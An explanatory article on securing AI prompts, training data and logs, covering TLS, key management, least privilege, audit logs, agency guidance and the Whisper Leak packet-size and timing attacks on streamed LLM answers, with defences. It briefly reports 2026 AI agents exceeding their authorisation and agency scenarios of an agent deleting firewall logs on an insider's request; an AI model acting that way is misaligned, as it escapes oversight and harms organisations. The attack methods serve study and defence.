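# Protecting AI data and monitoring tools from eavesdropping, interception and unauthorised access

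## Where AI data travels and how it is protected

AI data security is the part of computer security that covers the questions and documents users give AI systems, the answers they get back, the records developers use to train models, and the related logs. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies, uses the American intelligence community's definition of data security, the ability to "protect data resources from unauthorized discovery, access, use, modification, and/or destruction". This definition covers both secrecy (discovery, access and use) and tampering (modification and destruction). A check for tampering won't detect that a thief has copied a medical record, because the original is unchanged.

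Much of the work of protecting AI data and monitoring tools is ordinary IT security. AI systems differ mainly in how much data they gather in one place. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a guide to supply-chain risks from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies in other countries, explains that AI systems are attractive targets because they commonly collect and keep large amounts of data, much of it personal, for training or as context for answers.

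Engineers distinguish three states of data. Data in transit is crossing a network. Data at rest is stored, for example on a disk or in a backup. Data in use is in a processor's working memory while a program computes on it. Each state needs its own protection, because protecting data in one state does not protect it in the others.

AI data and monitoring tools need protection from several kinds of people and programs. Network observers can copy traffic as it passes. Other customers share the same AI service and sometimes the same machines. Outside intruders break in or log in with stolen credentials (the passwords, keys and access tokens that let a person or program into a system). Staff of the companies involved may have more access than their work requires, as may staff of vendors, outside companies that receive data or system access to do a job. AI agents are programs in which a language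 model chooses and carries out actions. They have been part of this group since summer 2026, when several companies' agents went beyond their authorisation and reached real organisations' systems (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

### The path of a prompt

Suppose a receptionist at a clinic pastes a patient's referral letter into an AI assistant and asks for a summary. The clinic bought the assistant from a software company that has no model of its own, so the company sends the request to an AI provider.

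The letter is unencrypted on the receptionist's computer, both on the screen and in the browser's memory. Any browser extension with permission to read the page can access it, and so can the clinic's IT department if it has installed monitoring software.

Before the request leaves the machine, the browser encrypts it with TLS (Transport Layer Security, the protocol that protects web traffic). The clinic's Wi-Fi, its internet provider and the carriers beyond then carry only encrypted data. Their operators can still record which servers the browser contacts, when, and how much data goes each way, and the size and timing of messages can be enough to reveal the topic of a chat. A common exception is a computer controlled by an employer, which can install its own certificate on the machine and decrypt traffic at a company proxy to inspect it.

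The TLS connection ends at the software company's servers, where the letter becomes readable again. Many such companies run a gateway, which is software that passes requests from an application to several AI services and often holds the keys to all of them. The gateway needs the request in unencrypted form to route it, so its administrators can read the letter, as can an intruder who gains control of the gateway. The gateway then opens a new TLS connection to the AI provider.

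The provider's server decrypts the request, splits the letter into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs the model on them. The processor works on numbers that stand for the tokens, but anyone who can inspect the server's memory can turn those numbers back into text. In an ordinary set-up, the provider's most privileged engineers can do this, and if the provider rents its machines, the cloud company could in principle do it too. Some providers now run models inside trusted execution environments, parts of a processor that isolate and encrypt data in use, to prevent even the machine's operator from reading it.

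The summary travels back the same way. The provider usually keeps the prompt and the answer in a log for a set period, to investigate abuse or trace faults, unless the customer has negotiated zero data retention (an arrangement under which the provider does not store them after processing). Employees and programs with permission to read the log can read the letter. The software company also keeps a copy, because its developers use a tracing tool, which records prompts, answers and the model's calls to other programs, to find out why an answer went wrong. If another firm hosts the tracing tool, that firm's privileged staff can read the letter too.

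The last stop is an analytics vendor, which counts how many people use the assistant and for how long. It doesn't need the letter for this, and normally receives only events, which record an account identifier, perhaps an email address, a browser type, a rough location and a time. The vendor's staff can read all of this in plain text. They can also read the letter if a developer has carelessly configured the software to send page contents.

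By this point the text has been readable on the receptionist's computer, on the software company's servers and gateway, on the model server, in the provider's log and in the tracing tool, even though TLS worked correctly on every connection.

### The path of a training record

An AI developer might license the transcript of a customer's call to a bank to train a customer service model. The bank's call-centre managers and whoever runs its recording system can read the transcript from the start. Before the bank hands it over, someone can mask it, which the NSA sheet describes as replacing sensitive details with false but realistic ones so that the dataset keeps its statistical properties. Masking is one of the few measures that still helps if all the others fail, because a thief who gets the masked transcript won't find the customer's real name or account number in it.

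The developer then sends the transcript to a labelling contractor, whose workers mark whether the bank's employee solved the problem or judged the caller's mood correctly. Encryption cannot keep the transcript from these workers, because they have to read it to label it. The contractor's administrators, subcontractors and software suppliers may be able to read it as well. The supply-chain guide advises organisations to confirm which AI vendors can access their data and how those vendors use it, and to know whether anyone transmits, processes or stores the data in a foreign country.

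The labelled transcript goes to the developer's training store. NCSC-NZ notes that datasets are often kept in a single location so that training programs can fetch them efficiently. Researchers, data engineers and the training programs can read the store's contents in unencrypted form. Some of the transcript may also remain in the model after training. An outsider who can question a model may be able to tell whether a particular record was in the training data or, in some cases, extract parts of it.

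If the clinic's AI provider uses conversations for training, the referral letter moves from the log store to the training store, where a new set of people can read it. The NSA and its partners ask organisations to apply the same security standards to user feedback that enters a model as to the original training data.

### How TLS protects data in transit

TLS has to let two machines with no prior contact, such as a browser and a server, agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper copies every message between them. They usually do this with a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Both start with the same large prime number p and the same number g. The browser generates a secret number a and sends A = g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The server generates a secret number b and sends B = g^b mod p. The browser then computes B^a mod p, the server computes A^b mod p, and both get g^(ab) mod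 p.

As a small example, let p = 23, g = 5, a = 4 and b = 3. The browser sends 4 and the server sends 10. The browser then calculates 10^4 mod 23, the server calculates 4^3 mod 23, and both get 18, a number that never crossed the network. Anyone could find the secrets here by trying every possibility. With a prime of several hundred digits, or with the now more common elliptic-curve variant, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them in a useful amount of time.

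The exchange alone could leave the browser sharing a secret with an impostor. To prove its identity, the server also sends a certificate, in which an organisation the browser trusts vouches that a particular public key belongs to a particular web address. The server then signs the messages exchanged so far with the matching private key. If the certificate and signature are valid, both sides derive encryption keys from the shared secret, one for each direction of traffic. They encrypt each block of data and attach a tag that won't match if anyone alters the block in transit. Because a and b are new for every connection, someone who records the traffic and later steals the server's private key still cannot read it.

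*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current text of the standard, gives the protocol's purpose as preventing eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery between a client and a server. This protection covers a single connection, so a request that passes through a gateway is protected only if both connections are secure and the gateway handles it properly. Internal links are easy to overlook. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that AI agents may communicate over insecure protocols, which lets an eavesdropper pick up sensitive data and instructions. They recommend mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates, for every call between agents and from agents to other services.

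### Encryption at rest and the people with keys

Systems commonly protect stored data with two layers of keys. A program that saves a batch of conversations generates a new data key and encrypts the batch with it. It then sends the data key to a separate key service, which encrypts it under a master key that never leaves the service, often because the master key is stored in tamper-resistant hardware. The program saves the encrypted data key next to the encrypted batch and discards the unencrypted copy of the key. To read the batch later, a program sends the encrypted data key to the service, which checks the program's identity and permissions before returning the decrypted key.

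This arrangement protects the data from anyone who obtains the storage but not access to the key service, such as a thief with a stolen disk, the buyer of a discarded drive, or an intruder who copies a backup. It also makes deletion quick, because destroying the only key to a dataset makes every copy of it unreadable.

Encryption at rest does not stop a person or program with permission to decrypt the data. The key service checks whether the identity behind a request has the right permission, but it cannot determine why the request was made. An analyst who looks up a former partner's conversations passes the check, as does an intruder with the analyst's stolen access token. Many cloud systems decrypt data automatically, so authorised users never notice that it was encrypted. After a breach, a company can truthfully state that it encrypted all its data at rest, but customers learn almost nothing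 from this if the intruder used an account that could read the data.

The separate key service is still useful because it adds a second access control, which the company can assign to different administrators, and can log each request for a key. But a program may keep a data key in memory after requesting it once and use it to read thousands of conversations, while the log shows only one request.

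### Limiting who may decrypt

Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. Most organisations apply it through role-based access, in which administrators attach permissions to a role, such as "billing support" or "abuse investigator", and assign people to roles. When someone changes jobs, an administrator can remove one role instead of finding and removing hundreds of separate permissions. But roles accumulate permissions over time. When one person needs another dataset for a project, an administrator adds it to the role, and everyone with that role keeps access after the project ends.

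ASD's ACSC and its partners describe the same failure in a calendar bot that can access all meeting data, not just the meetings of the user who asked. They also describe a hypothetical organisation that lets an AI agent sort customer support tickets and look up account information. The organisation connects a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access when the system starts. An intruder then takes over the component. The agent still relies on permission decisions it stored earlier, so the intruder can use account functions that should have required a fresh check each time, and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend checking identity and permission at every request.

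Administrators' access is hard to restrict because somebody has to be able to repair the log store. With temporary administrative access, often called just-in-time access, an engineer has no standing right to read customer data. She requests access, gives a reason, and receives it for a limited time, such as an hour, after which it expires automatically. Stolen credentials are then much less useful to an attacker, because on most days they give no access to sensitive data. The agencies want AI agents restricted in the same way, with credentials that expire when the job is complete and no ability to expand their own privileges.

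Two-person approval requires a colleague to agree to an engineer's access request, so an intruder has to compromise two people and a curious employee needs an accomplice. The control depends on the colleague reading each request carefully, and a team that approves forty a day will stop reading them. It also needs an emergency route for when no colleague is available, and attackers will look for that route. A sensible company keeps the route working and triggers an alarm whenever anyone uses it.

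### Logs that can serve as evidence

An audit log is a record of who accessed or changed what, and when. It cannot prevent a theft, but it may be the only way to find out afterwards whose data was stolen. To serve as evidence, each entry needs the identity of the individual person or program, the record concerned, the action, the time from a clock synchronised with the company's other clocks, the machine that sent the request, and whether the system allowed or refused it. For privileged access, it also needs the reason and the name of the approver. Shared accounts make entries less useful as evidence, because an entry under "admin" does not identify who acted. The log also has to include reads, because a log of changes will not show that someone copied a dataset. Many storage services record changes to settings by default but log individual reads only if someone turns this on.

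Logs need protection from the people and programs whose actions they record. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The agencies advise organisations to run agents where they have no write access to logs, and to hold any request to delete audit records until a human has reviewed it. Human administrators could also tamper with logs, so careful companies immediately send logs to a separate system run by different staff.

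A mathematical check can expose later changes to a log. The log stores each entry e_n with a fingerprint h_n = H(h_(n−1), e_n), calculated from the previous fingerprint and the entry itself. H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short code and gives a different code if the input changes at all. Altering entry 500 therefore changes its fingerprint and every one after it. An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate the fingerprints to hide a change, so the company must also regularly save the latest one somewhere the intruder cannot reach.

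Logs can also fail in more ordinary ways. A company may delete them after thirty days and discover the breach in the third month. They can be so large that nobody finds the entry that matters, and the agencies expect this problem to be worse with AI agents, whose long chains of reasoning produce bulky, repetitive records. An accurate entry can still mislead, because when an intruder works through a trusted agent, the log shows the agent doing things it has permission to do. A log that copies the full text of every conversation becomes another store of sensitive data. For most purposes, it is enough to record which employee opened which conversation, without copying its text.

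### The joint guidance of May 2025

The NSA sheet of May 2025 is the nearest thing to an official standard for this field, though it is advice with no legal force of its own. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They built it on CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which covers the operation of AI systems obtained from outside an organisation. The agencies recommended the 2025 sheet above all to system owners and administrators in defence and national security (NSA, 2025). They do not sort its ten practices by purpose, so the last column below is an interpretation.

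| Practice | What the agencies ask for | Mainly against |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources and provenance | Authoritative sources; a signed, append-only ledger of changes to data | Tampering |
| Integrity in storage and transport | Checksums and cryptographic hashes | Tampering |
| Digital signatures | A quantum-resistant signature on the original, and one on each revision from whoever made it | Tampering |
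| Trusted infrastructure | "Zero Trust" design, which checks every request wherever it comes from; secure enclaves for processing | Both |
| Classification and access control | Sensitivity levels, with controls to match | Disclosure |
| Encryption | Protection at rest, in transit and during processing | Disclosure |
| Secure storage | Certified devices that comply with the US standard FIPS 140-3 | Disclosure |
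| Privacy-preserving techniques | Masking, differential privacy, federated learning | Disclosure |
| Secure deletion | Proper erasure of drives before reuse or disposal | Disclosure |
| Continuing risk assessment | Regular reviews under established US frameworks | Both |

The agencies are most specific about encryption. They name AES-256, a cipher with a 256-bit key, as the de facto industry standard and consider it resistant to quantum computers. For data in transit, they recommend TLS with AES-256 or post-quantum encryption. These two options are not equivalent. AES-256 protects the traffic once both sides have a key, but a large quantum computer could break the Diffie–Hellman exchange that produced the key. An eavesdropper could therefore store traffic now and read it when such a machine exists, unless the key exchange is post-quantum.

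The agencies offer much less guidance on access control. They ask organisations to classify data by sensitivity and apply suitable controls, and say an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. A summary of a medical letter would then be as sensitive as the letter, including any copy in a log or tracing tool. For storage, they point to FIPS 140-3, which sets requirements for encryption hardware and software, and leave each organisation to assess which security level it needs. For drives about to be reused or discarded, they list three ways to delete data: cryptographic erasure (destroying the key), block erasure and overwriting. They set no limit on how long anyone may keep a prompt.

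Five of the ten practices in the table deal only with secrecy, but the rest of the document has little about it. The ten practices fill about three pages, while about eleven more cover three risks that almost entirely concern whether data is correct: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift, the gradual divergence of live data from the data on which a model trained. A typical passage warns that an attacker can buy expired web addresses that a public image dataset still points to and replace the pictures, in some cases for as little as $60. Secrecy hardly matters in that case because the pictures were already public. Insiders appear chiefly as people who might alter data, and the ledger that the agencies recommend records when data is changed but not when it is read. An organisation could therefore follow the sheet closely and prove that nobody had altered its training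 records without knowing who had read them.

The agencies refer readers to the US government's general catalogue of security controls for the rest, and they never claimed to replace it. *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, observes that the practices are not specific to AI. It also says the agencies recommend TLS 1.3 and access logging for storage. Both are good ideas, but neither appears in the agencies' text.

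The agencies seem not to have revised the sheet, but they have supplemented it with later guidance. The Australian copy of NSA (2025) gives 23 May 2025 as the date of both its first publication and its last update, and the May 2026 guidance on AI agents lists the original as further reading. In March 2026 the Australian centre reissued its supply-chain guide with agencies from seven other countries (ASD's ACSC, 2026). That guide deals more directly with who can read the data. It suggests that customers write security into their contracts with AI vendors, for example by restricting the use of their data for training, securing a right to audit and settling which side is responsible for what. The agent guidance two months later added detailed rules on privileges, expiring credentials and protected logs, though it focuses more on AI agents than on employees. American agencies have since issued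 advice on handling incidents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices from October, and *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports CISA's December advice on containing intrusions by agents faster.

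## Reading encrypted chats from packet sizes and timing: Whisper Leak

TLS hides the words of a chat with an AI service but not the size and timing of the encrypted packets. This leak is a side channel, meaning that it reveals information through something other than the content. Anyone on the network path can use it, including a government with access to an internet provider's equipment. Since 2024, several research groups have used packet sizes and timing to guess the topic of encrypted chats and, in narrow settings, to reconstruct part of the text. Whisper Leak, which two Microsoft researchers published in November 2025, is one of the broadest tests of commercial models for this leak.

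### Why a streamed answer leaves a trace

The encryption methods in general use with TLS turn a message of any length into a ciphertext of almost the same length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write the relationship as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant overhead. Some older methods round every message up to a multiple of 16 bytes, which hides small differences. TLS 1.3 allows a sender to add padding but doesn't require it, since padding uses bandwidth and the right amount depends on the application.

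Most AI services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it so that the user can start reading. When every token travels in its own packet, an eavesdropper learns the length of each one, in order. An answer sent in one piece would reveal only its total length and how long it took to arrive.

Suppose an assistant answers "Your test result was positive." and the model's tokens are the five words, each with any space before it, and the full stop. The tokens are 4, 5, 7, 4, 9 and 1 characters long. If formatting and encryption add 100 bytes to each token, the packets are 104, 105, 107, 104, 109 and 101 bytes long. An eavesdropper can subtract 100 from each to recover the token lengths without breaking the encryption.

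Other sentences have the same sequence of token lengths, such as "Your trip abroad was pleasant." But most strings of words with these lengths do not make sense in English, and an eavesdropper who knows that the traffic goes to a clinic's assistant can rule out the sentence about the trip. An answer of several hundred tokens produces a much more distinctive sequence. If the service sends tokens in pairs, the eavesdropper sees only the lengths 9, 11 and 10, which fit many more sentences.

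### The first attacks, in 2024

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky showed in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024) that an eavesdropper could reconstruct text from token lengths. They trained a language model to write plausible sentences that fit a sequence of lengths. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method reconstructed around 27% of AI models' answers. Cloudflare, which hosts AI models for other companies, responded in March 2024 by attaching a string of random length to every streamed token.

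That defence does not hide timing, which Carlini and Nasr (2024) used instead of sizes in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*. Timing depends on content because of the methods providers use to speed up large models. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which takes much less time than writing them one by one. The large model keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first one it rejects, and the small model starts drafting again from there. Text therefore arrives in quick bursts when it is predictable and slowly when it is surprising.

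On open-source systems, Carlini and Nasr could almost always tell which of two known prompts a user had sent, and could separate topics such as medical advice and coding help with over 90% precision. They learned less from the commercial services ChatGPT and Claude, where they could distinguish between specific messages or infer the language of the chat. They also recovered phone and credit card numbers from messages on open-source systems, but only if the attacker controlled part of what the user's device sent.

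Carlini and Nasr define the eavesdropper's task as guessing, better than chance, whether a user's message has the property of interest, when half of the messages do. The proportion is rarely half in real surveillance, which matters a great deal for Whisper Leak.

### How Microsoft tested 28 models

McDonald and Bar Or asked whether an eavesdropper could tell that a chat was about one particular topic, without trying to recover any text. That would be enough for some eavesdroppers. For example, a government looking for people who ask about a banned protest has little need for the chatbot's exact words. The topic might be detectable even when a service sends its tokens in groups, because the overall rhythm of the answer remains.

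The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as their target topic. They had a language model write 100 phrasings of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each phrasing 100 times to every model. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the question-and-answer site Quora once each. They added spaces at random places in every question so that a provider could not answer from a stored copy. They then shuffled the questions and recorded the encrypted traffic.

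The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier to separate the money-laundering chats from the rest. The first, LightGBM, builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors made by the earlier ones. The second, an LSTM, is a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward. The third was a small version of the language model BERT. To turn traffic recordings into text that BERT could read, the researchers sorted packet sizes and time gaps into 50 ranges each and gave every range its own invented word. They tried each classifier with sizes alone, timing alone and both together.

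For each test, the researchers held back 20 of the 100 phrasings, so the classifier had to identify the topic from wordings it had not been trained on. They did this five times, holding back different phrasings each time, and took the median score.

The score was AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged chats that are about the target topic, and recall is the share of target chats that the classifier flags. The classifier rates how likely each chat is to be a target, and the eavesdropper chooses the threshold above which a chat is flagged. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. AUPRC summarises the results across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 100%, while one that guesses at random scores about the share of targets in the test data, which here was probably 46%.

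McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but in their detailed results only 12 are above 98.0% and one is at exactly 98.0%, while 17 are above 97%. The difference is small, and an eavesdropper in their test could still separate the two groups of chats almost perfectly for more than half of the models. Packet sizes were enough in most cases.

A selection of their results follows. The last two columns are projections to a situation with 10,000 unrelated chats for every target.

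| Model and host | Best AUPRC | Estimated tokens per packet | Projected precision at 10% recall | Projected precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 99.4% | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 99.1% | 4.4 | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Groq) | 97.6% | 1.0 | 100% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 93.4% | 1.0 | 2.3% | 0.4% |
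| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 6.0 | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 83.5% | 55.3 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 77.5% | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Google's three Gemini models scored between 81.9% and 84.0%, and Amazon's two Nova models scored 71.2% and 77.5%. Grouping many tokens into each packet may explain the Gemini scores, but it can't explain Nova Pro's, because the researchers estimated that it sent about one token per packet. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus sent more than four tokens per packet and still scored 99.1%. The attack worked better against GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's servers than on Microsoft's, so scores depend on the system that delivers the model as well as the model itself.

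### What the projection to 10,000 chats can support

Nearly half of the chats in the test data were about money laundering. In real traffic almost none would be, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to 10,000 unrelated chats for each target chat. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision at 5% to 20% recall, meaning an eavesdropper would miss most of the target chats but flag no unrelated ones. For eight of these models, precision stayed at 100% at 50% recall. Microsoft wrote on its security blog that an internet provider or government agency could reliably identify people who ask about sensitive topics. It also cautioned that the precision figures are projections, limited by the volume and diversity of the test data.

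This limit is more serious than it sounds. Let r be recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of unrelated chats that the classifier wrongly flags. With 10,000 unrelated chats per target,

precision = r / (r + 10,000 f)

If the false-alarm rate f is zero, precision is 100% whatever the recall, but a test with no false alarms doesn't prove that f is zero. The chance of seeing none in N independent chats is (1 − f)^N. It falls to 5% when f is about 3/N, so a test with no false alarms shows, with 95% confidence, only that f is below roughly 3/N. McDonald and Bar Or do not make this calculation, but their published figures are enough to do it.

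In the most generous case, all 11,716 unrelated chats were in the test and the classifier flagged none of them. Even then, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3/11,716, or about 0.026%, which would mean 2.56 false alarms per 10,000 unrelated chats. If there were one target chat for every 10,000 unrelated ones, an eavesdropper with 10% recall would catch an average of 0.1 target chats. Precision, the share of flagged chats that are real targets, would then be 0.1 / (0.1 + 2.56), or about 4%.

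The real test was probably smaller. McDonald and Bar Or don't say how many unrelated chats it included, and their description of the method puts all of them into training and validation, which would leave none to test on. The most likely number is 2,343, a fifth of the total, because they also held back a fifth of the target phrasings. Several results fit this number. One false alarm in 2,343 chats gives a projected precision of 10.5% at 50% recall and 2.3% at 10% recall, and both figures appear repeatedly in their results. The worst classifiers scored about 46%, as guessing would with 2,000 target chats and 2,343 others. With a test of this size, the same calculation allows precision as low as 0.8% at 10% recall.

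If this is right, a single wrongly flagged chat accounts for the difference between the most alarming results and the mild ones. At 10% recall, for example, GPT-4o mini has a projected precision of 100% on OpenAI's servers and 2.3% on Microsoft's.

The 4% and 0.8% figures are the lowest precision values consistent with a test that produced no false alarms, and the true values could be far higher. To show that at least half of the flagged chats would be genuine at 10% recall, researchers would need to test about 300,000 unrelated chats without a false alarm. McDonald and Bar Or collected a larger set of 121,111 recordings for one model, GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers, but they used it to study how AUPRC improves with more training data.

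The choice of unrelated questions probably also made the classifiers look better than they are. The paper's examples include questions about rainbows, infatuation and coding bootcamps. A random sample of Quora questions would include few about tax evasion or bank secrecy, the topics an eavesdropper would most easily confuse with money laundering.

McDonald and Bar Or argue, however, that their results are a lower bound on what a determined eavesdropper could do. AUPRC kept rising as they added training data, and they tested only single questions, while longer conversations would reveal more. An eavesdropper could also watch the same person repeatedly. If one user in 10,000 regularly asks about the topic and the false-alarm rate is 0.026%, as above, the odds after one flagged chat are about 25 to 1 that the person is not such a user. After a second flagged chat, the odds are about 15 to 1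 that they are, provided the errors are independent. The errors may well not be independent, because an accountant who asks about financial regulation every day could set off the same false alarm every day. And at 10% recall, two chats about the topic would both be flagged only 1% of the time.

Whisper Leak shows that chat topics leak through TLS, and that for many models they leaked strongly before providers changed anything, but not that a government could pick single chats out of a whole country's traffic with almost no mistakes. A list of mostly innocent suspects can still do great harm if the people who use it don't care about mistakes.

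### Attempts to recover the text

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NETECHO*, tried to recover whole conversations. Their attacker uses the same AI application as the victim and builds a library of questions and answers, each with a recording of its traffic. Software finds the recordings that most resemble the victim's, and a language model writes an answer similar in meaning to the stored ones that fits the lengths observed in the victim's traffic. A second model guesses the question. The researchers repeat the process to improve the guesses.

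They tested this on medical and legal conversations with applications built on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen3, and report recovering about 70% of each conversation on average. They count an attempt as a success if the recovered text is at least 50% similar to the original, and 95% of attempts met this standard.

These percentages can mislead, because a guess could pass the 50% mark and still name the wrong disease. The medical questions followed a common format, so any two of them were much alike. The stored medical questions that the software looked up were already about 80% similar to the victim's before any reconstruction began, averaged over the paper's three measures of similarity. The recovery rate that Zhang and colleagues report for medical questions is also 80%.

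The legal answers are better evidence that text can leak. On a measure that compares texts character by character, the stored answers scored 0.42 against the victim's. Reconstruction raised the score to 0.86 for a GPT-4o chatbot that sent one token at a time, but only to 0.49 for GPT-4o's API (the interface through which other software calls the model) when it sent tokens mostly in pairs. So an eavesdropper who has studied an application and knows what its users tend to ask can sometimes recover a good part of an answer, but even modest grouping of tokens makes this much harder.

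Wei and colleagues studied packet sizes in systems that use speculative decoding. When the large model accepts several tokens drafted by a small model, the server often sends them together in a bigger packet, so an eavesdropper can tell from packet sizes which stretches of text the small model guessed correctly. The researchers recorded the traffic from 50 medical questions with four versions of the technique. At a low randomness setting, a classifier identified which question a user had asked in 77.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the version, compared with 2% for random guessing. At a higher setting, accuracy fell to 24% for the EAGLE version but was still 99.6% for the REST version.

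In these tests, the attacker had already recorded the exact wording of every question. When Wei and colleagues rephrased the questions, accuracy dropped to at most 40% with REST and about 20% with the two other versions they tried. Those rates are still well above chance, but an eavesdropper would be wrong most of the time.

They also compared packet sizes with timing, using a server more than 1,500 miles from the user. Sizes identified the question 77.6% of the time, and timing only 14.4%. When they simulated a busy server, timing's accuracy fell to 6.4%, while sizes worked as well as before. Timing is noisier because network delays disturb it.

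REST also has a weakness that concerns stored data more than network traffic. It drafts tokens by looking them up in a collection of earlier text, and an ordinary user can learn what the collection contains by noticing which drafts succeed. Wei and colleagues extracted more than 25 tokens a second this way. They recommend that providers fill such collections only with public text.

### The benchmark of September 2026

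Each of these groups used its own data, so their results are hard to compare. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues published a common dataset in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026). They sent each of 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, producing 60,000 chats, and also recorded the traffic from teams of AI agents working on shared tasks.

In their abstract, the researchers report identifying the model with 97.7% accuracy, the category of the prompt (such as summarising, coding or mathematics) with 76.7%, and the task of a team of agents with up to 90.7%. Their detailed results are lower, at 95.7%, 67.4% and about 86%, and they don't explain the difference. Guessing would give 10%, 16.7% and 10%.

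The 67.4% figure is based only on traffic from the model to the user. Pouryousef and colleagues separated the two directions because prompt length differed between categories. The typical request in one category was 18 times as large as in another, and the size and timing of requests alone gave 51.7% accuracy. Coding and mathematics were the easiest to confuse with each other because the models answered both in a similar step-by-step form.

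The newest results are on agents, which may call a model dozens of times for one job. The pattern of calls differs between tasks such as fixing a software bug and reviewing a contract. An eavesdropper who could see the traffic of only one agent in a team identified the task in 66.5% of runs when the agents all exchanged messages with one another, and in 78% when a central planner coordinated them. Accuracy fell to about 52% if the eavesdropper had trained on traffic from teams organised the other way.

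In all of these tests, each chat belonged to one of six categories and each job to one of ten, and the classifier already had examples of every category. A real eavesdropper would also meet chats that fit none of the categories, and a classifier that must choose from a fixed list would mislabel them. The models were small, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and ran on the researchers' own server. All the agents used the same 3-billion-parameter model. Commercial services run much larger models, group requests from many customers and change their software often, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to them.

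### Padding, batching and dummy packets

Random padding adds a string of unpredictable length to each piece of an answer, so that packet size no longer reveals token length. McDonald and Bar Or tested Microsoft's current version on GPT-4o mini, and AUPRC fell from 97.5% to 92.9%. Although the drop looks small, Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical. The projections give this view some support, since models with scores near 93% also had low projected precision, but they are based on the same small test as the 100% figures. Scores also vary between rounds of data collection. In the main experiment, the same type of classifier scored 91.3% on GPT-4o mini at Microsoft without padding, lower than the 92.9% it scored here with padding.

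More padding gives more protection but uses more bandwidth. Wei and colleagues found that random padding of up to 48 bytes brought the attack's accuracy close to guessing for two versions of speculative decoding, but left it at 27% to 34% for REST. This padding made the text portion of the packets up to 8.7 times as large. When they padded every packet to 1,024 bytes, accuracy fell to guessing level for all versions, but the text portion became 230 times as large.

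The figure of 230 overstates how much data full padding adds, because it leaves out the formatting that surrounds each token. Zhang and colleagues measured about 264 bytes of formatting around each group of tokens on DeepSeek's API. Padding the text in such a packet from four or five bytes to 1,024 would make the packet about five times as large. The extra data is small for a text chat, but a provider with hundreds of millions of users would notice it.

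Batching, which means collecting several tokens before sending them, uses no extra bandwidth but makes the text appear in bursts. McDonald and Bar Or simulated batches of five tokens and found that this removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried. They could not explain why GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's servers was an exception, with AUPRC falling only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Wei and colleagues collected the output of 20 rounds of speculative decoding into each packet, a delay long enough to lose much of the benefit of streaming. A classifier still identified the question 52% of the time with REST.

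Packet injection mixes dummy packets with the real ones. It doesn't delay the user's text, but total traffic grows two to three times. In McDonald and Bar Or's simulation, the AUPRC of a classifier that used only packet sizes fell from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 mini, but did not fall for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues found that adding up to 20% more packets reduced the accuracy of topic guessing by only about 2% on average, while doubling the number of packets reduced it to between 12% and 39%.

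Each of these defences still leaks some information. Padding does not change the timing or number of packets. Batching hides the individual tokens, but an eavesdropper can still see the total length of each group and the time between groups. For the Gemini models, which batch heavily, LightGBM did better with timing alone than with sizes alone. Even if a service pads every token to the same length, speculative decoding can reveal how many tokens it sends at a time. Wei and colleagues used this to identify more than half of the questions.

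Pouryousef and colleagues make a similar point from their benchmark. Their classifier still identified the model about 96% of the time when they withheld either all the packet-size measurements or all the timing measurements. A real defence would achieve more than this suggests, because the classifier could still use measurements of bursts (runs of packets in the same direction). These are derived from packet sizes and times, so real padding would distort them too.

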